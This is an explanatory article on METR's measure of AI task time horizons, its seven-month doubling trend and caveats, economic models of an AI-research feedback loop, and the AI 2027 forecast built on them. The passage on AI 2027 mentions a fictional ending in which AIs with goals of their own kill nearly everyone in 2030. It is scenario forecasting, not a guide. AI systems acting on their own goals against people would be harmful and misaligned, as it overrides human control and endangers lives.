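# AI Task Time Horizons and Expectations of a Faster Takeoff

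## Takeoff, automated AI research, and task length as a measure of ability

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Since no system succeeds at every task of a given length, the figure is always given for a particular success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. A month later the scenario *AI 2027* used it to forecast when AI could take over the work of building better AI, and how quickly AI might improve after that. Much of the later argument over time horizons is about whether measurements on software tasks can support such forecasts.

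### Agents and benchmarks

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and shows it the state of a computer. The scaffold runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating this until the model submits an answer.

Researchers mostly measure models and agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein says that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, and that scores climb as developers improve the models, until they reach 100% or errors in the benchmark stop them from rising further. The benchmark is then saturated and can no longer show which of two strong models is better.

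Benchmark scores are hard to interpret even long before saturation. A model that gets 70% on a test might be able to do most of a job, or none of it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Many benchmarks consist of artificial puzzles that nobody would pay to have solved. Some benchmark makers, including those behind the exam-style Humanity's Last Exam, deliberately keep the questions that the best models at the time get wrong, which makes AI look worse relative to humans than a fair sample of questions would. Benchmarks also share no common scale, so comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with a model from 2025 depended on someone's judgement of how much harder the newer tests were.

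More realistic tasks help only up to a point. Kwa and colleagues list several ways their own tasks differ from real work. A program scores every answer, which rules out open-ended work whose quality someone has to judge. The agent never has to deal with other agents, its environment changes only when it acts, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. The tasks also need little background knowledge, whereas a programmer who has maintained a program for years remembers its past bugs and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a proper repair. Rein mentions a colleague who would not call any of METR's tasks messy, partly because the instructions spell out what to do, and in many jobs working that out is much of the difficulty. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI to automate most AI research within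 a few years, but they also grant that success on benchmarks can fail to make anyone more productive.

### Timelines and takeoff

In this literature, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given ability. The ability might be narrow, such as writing code as well as the best engineers, or it might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) describes as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up after AI begins to do much of AI research, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff.

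People often conflate when AI will take over most AI research with how quickly AI will improve afterwards, perhaps because those who expect AI soon also tend to expect a fast takeoff. But someone can expect one without the other. Suppose Ana expects AI to take over most AI research in 2028, with progress speeding up only modestly afterwards, so that AI outperforms the best human experts in every field by 2038. Ben expects AI to take over the research in 2040 and to outperform those experts within six months. Ana has the earlier timeline and the slower takeoff. The record of AI progress so far is fairly direct evidence about whether 2028 or 2040 is the better guess. It is much weaker evidence about whether takeoff will last ten years or six months, because that depends on what happens once AI labour replaces human labour, and the record comes from years when humans did nearly all the research.

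### The feedback loop

The case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop. AI systems become good enough to do part of the research at an AI company, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. With this extra labour, the company finds better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms produce a model that is more capable, or one that needs less compute, so the company can run more copies on the same chips. The new model does a larger share of the research, and the cycle repeats. Chan and colleagues use the term intelligence explosion for the extreme result, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less.

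They concentrate on software because the feedback loop is faster there. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips require factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at running costs similar to today's, one leading developer's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

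Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the loop into two equations:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}, \qquad L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the company's algorithms and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves. Research effort $F$ combines $K$, the computing power ("compute") available for experiments, with $L$, the research labour. Labour is the number of human staff $H$ plus the number of AI researchers, which equals the compute set aside for running them, $K_{\text{inf}}$, times $A$, divided by the compute $c$ that one AI researcher needs. The loop arises because $L$ depends on $A$. The exponent $\phi$ captures whether ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, captures the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. The constant $\theta$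 only sets the scale.

If labour can always substitute for experiments, progress accelerates when $\phi + \lambda$ is greater than 1. If each is 0.6, every doubling of algorithm quality takes about 13% less time than the one before, which is called superexponential growth. If each is 0.4, every doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Chan and colleagues use an equivalent test, in which the ratio $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$ must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data behind these estimates are limited.

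The most likely obstacle is a shortage of compute for experiments, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company that gained a million AI researchers and no new hardware could plan its experiments much more carefully but could not run many more of them. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace brute-force testing, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute. When it is below 1, the available compute limits research effort however many researchers there are, and an explosion then requires $\phi$ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed staff of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI help.

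They estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and two models fitted to the same 27 data points gave opposite answers. In their basic model $\sigma$ is about 2.6, which would allow the loop to continue. Their other model measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It puts $\sigma$ at about −0.1, in effect zero, which would stall the loop. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries and companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they were substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that each near-full-size experiment became more expensive, and companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that labor could not easily replace them.

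Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu lacked data, so they assumed that every company in every year spent one third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs or researchers can keep using small ones to predict what works at scale.

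A shortage of compute could also limit the final training run, separately from experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes these two shortages but leaves both out of its model, which covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. A large training run can also take three months or more, and extra researchers do not obviously shorten it.

### Rating AI by task length before 2025

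Forecasters need to estimate how close AI is to doing research labour before they can say when the loop might start. In 2020 the best-known estimates were based on computing power. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's work on AI timelines, concluded that $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Some of its sample tasks had time limits, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week, but Carlsmith did not use these limits to rate AI systems.

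Task length became more central in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth. Drawing on Carlsmith's figures, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system. Her estimate depended on what she called the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For example, a bad business strategy may take years to show, while a wrong word in a sentence shows up at once. Training cost in her formula is proportional to this length. For a model of 3 billion parameters that learns new video games as fast as people do, she assumed a horizon of one hour and estimated a training cost of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or some $200 million. A horizon of one second would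 have made that 3,600 times cheaper. She thought anything from a second to several years was plausible for transformative AI, and this was her largest source of uncertainty.

Effective horizon length describes a training problem, not a finished model's ability, but Cotra came close to using it as a measure of ability. She expected work made up of short, repetitive tasks, such as customer service calls and routine coding, to be the easiest to automate. In a footnote, she observed that the tasks GPT-3 did well would mostly take a person under a minute. The dates her report forecast have held up badly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a later finding that she had underestimated the growth of effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms.

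The idea in its present form comes from Richard Ngo. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed comparing AI with humans who have limited time, instead of treating AGI as a single threshold. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-second AGI recognises objects in pictures and judges whether a sentence is grammatical. At one minute it answers questions about a short text, at one hour it sits exams and does most white-collar tasks, and at one month it writes large software applications and makes scientific discoveries. At one year it beats humans at basically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 had reached one second and were close to one minute. He expected length to matter mainly because staying coherent over time is hard, and because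 the longer a language model works, the further it drifts from its training data.

The comments under the post contain much of the later debate. Asked for dates, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted the scale but expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, partly because skill at half-hour tasks would carry over to longer ones with little extra training, and partly because AI that good would already be speeding up AI research.

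Another commenter objected to measuring AI ability by task length. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the summary seemed within reach of AI and the sensor seemed to need breakthroughs. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time. He made the weaker, testable claim that it would become able to do them closer together than one would otherwise expect.

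Task length appealed to forecasters because it gave them a practical way to plot AI progress. Rein says METR essentially wanted a vertical axis. The time a task takes people, from seconds to hours, can describe both a weak model that picks out which file probably holds a password and a strong one that repairs a damaged neural network, without changing the test or the unit. Length also seemed to capture something that difficulty misses. By 2025 models could answer doctoral-level science questions but still struggled with errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein compares this to the 1940s, when multiplying ten-digit numbers was hard for people and about to become trivial for machines. He suggests that task length may track the number of steps an agent has to get right, though he admits that nobody has found a good way to count steps.

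A scale in human time can be applied to the research work forecasters care about, because that work consists of tasks that take days, weeks and months. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts a straight line as a good starting point for a forecast. It is much less clear where on that line the feedback loop begins. Rein told AXRP that METR would be much more concerned at around forty hours, a week of work, but called this a rough heuristic. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder problem: if improving AI takes five abilities, it matters a great deal whether AI has four of them or all five, and a single number for task length may not show which.

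## March 2025: the measurement and the seven-month doubling

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, in a paper and a shorter post, both titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The post reported that the length of task the best AI agents complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. It then plotted those lengths against the models' release dates. Kwa and colleagues later revised the paper for NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, and added newer models, most importantly OpenAI's o3. Several figures changed as a result.

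### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering problems rated at eight hours each. The other 66 are new questions called Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA, which take people between 1 and 30 seconds.

In one SWAA question, the model has to pick the shell script, a file of commands for the operating system, from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. That takes a programmer about three seconds. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent gets a program that tests trading strategies on past data and has to rewrite parts of it for a graphics chip, aiming to make it 30 times faster without losing any features. Kwa and colleagues think a task has to take about an hour before it could be a paid project on its own, so much of the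 suite consists of pieces of projects.

They added the short questions to get a longer record. Their exploratory work used only HCAST and RE-Bench and gave a doubling time of about six months. But it included just two models from 2023, the error bars were very wide, and the doubling time fell to about three months when they kept only the models from 2024. They couldn't go further back with these tasks because GPT-3 failed all of them. Only much easier questions could separate GPT-2 from GPT-3 and extend the trend back to 2019.

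Almost all the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. Rein told AXRP that METR chose these fields because it worries most about what AI could do in them, AI companies put more effort into them than into others, and a program can check the answers. He accepts that this choice can make AI look more capable than it is at other work.

### Timing the humans

METR hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they could. These baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues used over 800 of the baseliners' attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

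Baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA questions but in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR discarded the failures and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein prefers the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others and would otherwise dominate the estimate. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable baselines.

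Discarding failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours, and statisticians have methods for using such information. *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a METR note by one of the paper's lead authors, explains that METR left the failures out because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons, and estimates that ordinary averages would have made the tasks about 25% longer. METR could have defended either choice, and applying the same one throughout mattered most.

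Filan raised a different problem, which comes from timing only people who can do the task. Someone who knows long multiplication can work out 67 times 34 by hand in a couple of minutes. Someone who has studied calculus might solve an easy differential equation in about the same time, even though the equation is in some sense harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure.

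The separation is imperfect, as one of Rein's examples shows. The agent has to find two different inputs that produce the same code under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The task counts as long, although Rein thinks its difficulty lies more in knowing the published attacks than in taking many steps.

### From test results to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 models that were among the best of their time and four that were slightly behind, running each agent about eight times on each task. They marked each run as a success or a failure, setting the pass mark at human level for tasks that produced a graded score. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

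The results depend on how much effort METR put into the scaffolds. It spent two to three engineer-weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the same scaffolds with at most small changes for the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore regard the scores as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do. They gave GPT-2 zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task because it can only read short texts and so could not use the scaffold.

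They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which predicts the probability of success from the length of the task:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When the two are equal, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, if $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is 110 minutes, the model should succeed on about 67% of 55-minute tasks and 33% of 220-minute tasks. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve, and for these models it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

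Some HCAST tasks are variations on one another, so the fit gives less weight to tasks from large families. Each task in a family of $n$ counts for $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nine similar tasks together count as much as three unrelated ones.

The method borrows from item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. The usual version estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from the same answers. METR instead uses the log of the time humans take to complete a task as its difficulty, so each model's horizon can be calculated without reference to other models and is expressed in minutes rather than as an abstract score.

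The curve fits fairly well, but success rates drop sharply where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of SWAA questions and 1% of HCAST tasks. Its horizon must lie near that boundary, where the tasks change from answering a question to operating a computer. The curve models this change in the kind of task only as a change in length.

### The trend from 2019 to 2025

The last step is a straight-line regression of the log of the horizon on the model's release date:

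$$\log h = a + b\,T, \qquad D = \frac{\log 2}{b}$$

$T$ is the release date, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. A straight line on a log scale represents exponential growth, so $h$ has a constant doubling time of $D$ days.

The 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. This 3,300-fold increase amounts to between 11 and 12 doublings in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They calculated the interval from 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. An exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation in the log of the horizon, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly.

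Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. But it fits the explanation that newer models do longer tasks partly because they recover from mistakes.

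### Why the slope is more certain than any one horizon

Each model's horizon was uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, but the doubling time was uncertain by only about 19%. The doubling time is more certain because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Tasks that take a person an hour can vary greatly in difficulty for AI. If METR happened to pick ones that are hard for AI, every model's horizon came out too low by a similar factor. On a log scale, that moves the whole trend line down but barely changes its slope, which sets the doubling time.

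Choices in the analysis can also change a single model's horizon substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 results, had a horizon of 54 minutes, which rose to nearly two hours when Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit for graded scores. They think partial credit overstates what recent models can do, because earning half marks on average is easier than matching a human half the time. The fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting this in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models.

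The human times are noisy too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single baseline attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times are therefore likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

For a forecast, errors of this kind matter less than errors in the slope. If every horizon is ten times too high, the forecast is off by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at seven months each. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, horizons start at o1's 39 minutes and double every 218 days, reaching one month of work after eight doublings, or 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8.

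The argument applies only to errors that affect all task lengths by a similar factor. If METR overestimated the length of long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, the slope would be too steep. The effect over the full record would still be small, because task lengths span a range of roughly 10,000 to 1. One spurious doubling among 11 or 12 would shorten the measured doubling time by less than a tenth.

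The limitations note applies similar reasoning to the other end of the trend line, concluding that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. That seems to slightly understate the effect. Going by the endpoints alone, a horizon of 0.5 seconds instead of 2 would add two doublings and shorten the doubling time by about 15%, though the trend would still be roughly two doublings a year.

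### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The same reasoning counts against the claim that growth had sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend, with $p = 0.006$, so a model this far above the line would be very unlikely if the old trend still held. The doubling time fitted only to 2024 models was 143 days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) summarised the evidence as a doubling every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024.

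The faster trend is based on only seven frontier models covering a little over a year, during which the horizon doubled perhaps three times. One spurious doubling would account for a third of the growth. METR most often lacked baselines for the long tasks that separate these models, and Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of those tasks could distort the measured acceleration. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the difference from the seven-month trend might be noise and that they had low confidence in the 2024–2025 trend.

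There was a plausible cause for faster growth, though. Around 2024, AI companies began training models to complete long sequences of actions by rewarding them when the final result was correct. Kwa and colleagues thought this would more likely than not speed up growth, but it could also be a one-time gain that ends once companies have made the easy improvements.

*METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, from April 2025, includes a guess that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can train on directly, and every seven months on more realistic ones. If that is right, a faster trend on METR's chart would reflect real progress on METR's tasks but overstate progress on more realistic ones.

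### Extrapolating to one month

A time horizon and a doubling time are enough for a simple forecast:

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{target}}}{h_{\text{now}}}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. To reach it from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the horizon has to grow 91-fold, which takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that takes about three years and eight months, until around the end of 2028. At four months per doubling, it takes 26 months, until mid-2027. Rein said a forty-hour horizon would make METR much more concerned. The formula puts that horizon at about October 2027 on the slower trend and about October 2026 on the faster one.

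Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon is later, in mid-2029, because they extend the fitted line rather than starting from o3. Since o3 was above the line, starting from it assumes that its lead will last. Traced back from mid-2029, the line gives a horizon of only about an hour in April 2025. The two methods differ by about one doubling, so most of the disagreement between forecasters who use this trend comes from the choice of doubling time.

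The dates changed between the two versions of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. In the later version, the introduction and the discussion give different endpoints for the 80% confidence interval. The extrapolation section gives the interval's width as about two years, which matches the discussion.

| | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
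| Leading model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 54 minutes | o3, 110 minutes |
| Frontier models behind the 2024–2025 trend | 6 | 7 |
| One-month horizon, central estimate | Late 2029 | Mid-2029 |
| One-month horizon, 80% interval | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 (introduction) or mid-2030 (discussion) |

The estimate of o3's time horizon also changed, from about an hour and a half in METR's preliminary evaluation to 110 minutes in the conference version of the paper. The estimated doubling time stayed at about seven months.

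The intervals are narrow because they cover only measurement noise. They assume that the past trend continues, and they apply only to tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two limitations. They expected a shortage of computing power to slow growth somewhat, since the compute used to train leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 and might not grow as much again within five years. But they also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time until AI reaches a one-month horizon. The straight-line extrapolation omits this feedback loop, which is the mechanism behind a fast takeoff.

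They chose one month for two reasons. Ngo had described what a one-month AGI could do, and new employees finish settling in and start to be useful after roughly a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn how an organisation works, as a new employee does, and take on jobs that depend on that knowledge.

Neither reason carries over fully to METR's measurement. Ngo's threshold covers most cognitive tasks, while Kwa and colleagues say their measurement covers only software and research. The second reason carries over even less, because every METR task is self-contained, none involves working with a person over several exchanges, and the longest takes about 30 hours. A trend line that reaches 167 hours on such tasks would not show that an AI had learned its way around a company. The limitations note makes a similar point about a three-year horizon. It could mean that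 the AI can replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone, and METR has no tasks that could distinguish the two.

### What a time horizon is not

The chart soon reached people who had not read about the method behind it. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who took it as evidence that AGI was close, people worried about AI safety who took it as a sign of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives who changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. METR had not measured how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

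A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. An agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or run for ten hours on a task and fail, which would not raise its horizon.

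Long tasks are also different from large amounts of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems solved in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a particular sentence is similar, because a company could split the text among many workers or copies of an AI. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Hiring a thousand more people would not save much time on a task like that.

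The human baseliners had never seen the projects before, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a freelancer or new employee could do in two hours. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents less work than someone who already knows the project would do in a normal working day.

A model with a given 50% horizon can reliably succeed on some tasks of that length and reliably fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the 50% figure reflects which tasks the model can do, and only part of it reflects luck from one attempt to the next.

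People also read too much into small gaps between models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizon estimates because the models are tested on the same tasks, but METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't necessarily double how much work it automates, and assuming that it does is the most important mistake in forecasting takeoff. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures are probably more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. To estimate how much faster research would go, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the agent, checking its output and doing the remaining work by hand. The time horizon data don't include this information, so researchers would have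 to get it elsewhere, such as from screen recordings of people working with AI.

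## April 2025: AI 2027 turns the trend into a takeoff forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast that, unlike METR's extrapolation, included the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which in March 2027 builds an AI that codes better than the company's best engineers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI in the scenario passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, meaning it far outperforms the best humans at every cognitive task, by early 2028. In the ending that the group thought more likely, AIs with goals of their own kill nearly everyone in 2030.

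In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, co-author Eli Lifland says that 2027 was the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing in early 2024, so the year did not come from METR's chart. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that companies had barely started training it on those. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the whole story would have taken a lot of work, and the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

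METR's results gave the group a trend to extrapolate. They also helped move Lifland's median forecast for broadly superhuman AI from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

The forecast first estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, then how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence.

### Extending METR's trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition does not cover deciding which experiments to run.

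Their first method extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon such a coder would need. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and count in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Their doubling time is 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9. The 4.5 months is a compromise between seven months for METR's trend since 2019, 3.5 months for the trend since 2024, and 2.5 months for the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real open-source projects.

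The forecasters disagreed most about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic, who worked at METR, chose about a month and a half, because he thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate much of AI research with a little human help. Lifland thought the coder would have to handle six-month projects at a real company. He raised this to a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks, because those tasks lack difficulties such as poor feedback and METR timed people who were new to each project and not the best in their field. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. The AI Futures Project explained that he thought METR's tasks might be so much easier than real work that an enormous horizon on them would correspond to a few months on the job.

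Getting from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about 10 doublings, and getting to ten years takes a little over 16. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach Jurkovic's required horizon in December 2028 and Lifland's in April 2031. They used the same doubling time, so the gap of more than two years comes entirely from the horizon each thought a coder would need.

Two smaller adjustments delay the date by about three months overall. The forecast adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than the ones they release.

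The last input is the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave 50%, 40% and 10%. In their superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

### The case for superexponential growth

The case rested partly on the apparent speed-up since 2024 and partly on the skills that long tasks require. For people, going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks seems a bigger step than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks.

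The AI Futures Project gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook using ordinary skills such as programming and hiring, and general ones such as learning new skills and working out which to use next, rather than a special ability to do twenty-year projects. On this view, an AI that acquired the general skills could apply them to projects of any length. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks would therefore take more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are increases of roughly 100,000-fold.

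Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure that this applies to AI, which so far has beaten people more through knowledge than through general reasoning. Growth could even slow, for example if each new task length required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

A more abstract argument starts from an AI that is better than the best human at every task, however long, and succeeds at least 80% of the time on anything people can do. Its 80% horizon is infinite, because its success rate stays at or above 80% at every task length. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is finite on every future date, so if such an AI is ever built, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. METR (2026) calls this a good argument. An infinite horizon does not imply unlimited ability, since this AI could still fail one task in five.

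The argument depends on what counts as success. Lifland and Jurkovic concede in a footnote that METR measures how often an AI succeeds, regardless of whether it outperforms a human. People's success rates also fall on longer tasks, so an AI could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon. METR's fitted curve assumes a finite horizon because its predicted success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer, whereas an infinite horizon would require that rate to level off.

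Lifland told AXRP that he expected the curve to flatten as AI got better at long tasks, but that this did not seem to be happening yet. He preferred a definition that assumes a person will always finish a task eventually. Under it, an AI that was very likely to finish any task before the best human would have a success rate close to 100% at every task length. Filan noted that because METR times only people who succeed, a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour would count as a one-hour task.

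Even if the argument is right, it implies only that growth must eventually become superexponential. That could happen at a horizon of one day or one century, and Lifland and Jurkovic said it was unclear how much the argument supported superexponential growth over the range they were forecasting.

### How the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the first $n$ doublings take

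$$T_n = 4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n)\ \text{months}.$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a trend that starts in March 2025 reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028. The table compares this with a constant doubling time and leaves out the smaller adjustments and any help from AI.

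| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week | 7.3 | December 2027 | March 2027 |
| About a month and a half (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | November 2033 | August 2028 |
| Infinite | – | Never | December 2028 |

With superexponential growth, the required horizon matters much less. The gap between Jurkovic's and Lifland's dates falls from 28 months to about eight, and raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years adds only four months. The starting horizon has no effect on the date when the horizon becomes infinite, a property the blogger titotal criticised in June 2025.

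The date depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in September 2032. At 2%, it would take almost 19 years. Lifland told AXRP that 10% was a crude choice that had seemed roughly reasonable, and the original model included no uncertainty about it.

METR says there is little data on how superexponential the growth in time horizons will be, and that the AI Futures Project's later model is highly sensitive to this. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* gives an example from that model, using settings chosen to match a 2027 scenario. If each doubling is as hard as the last, instead of 15% easier, the forecast for superintelligence moves from December 2027 to November 2034.

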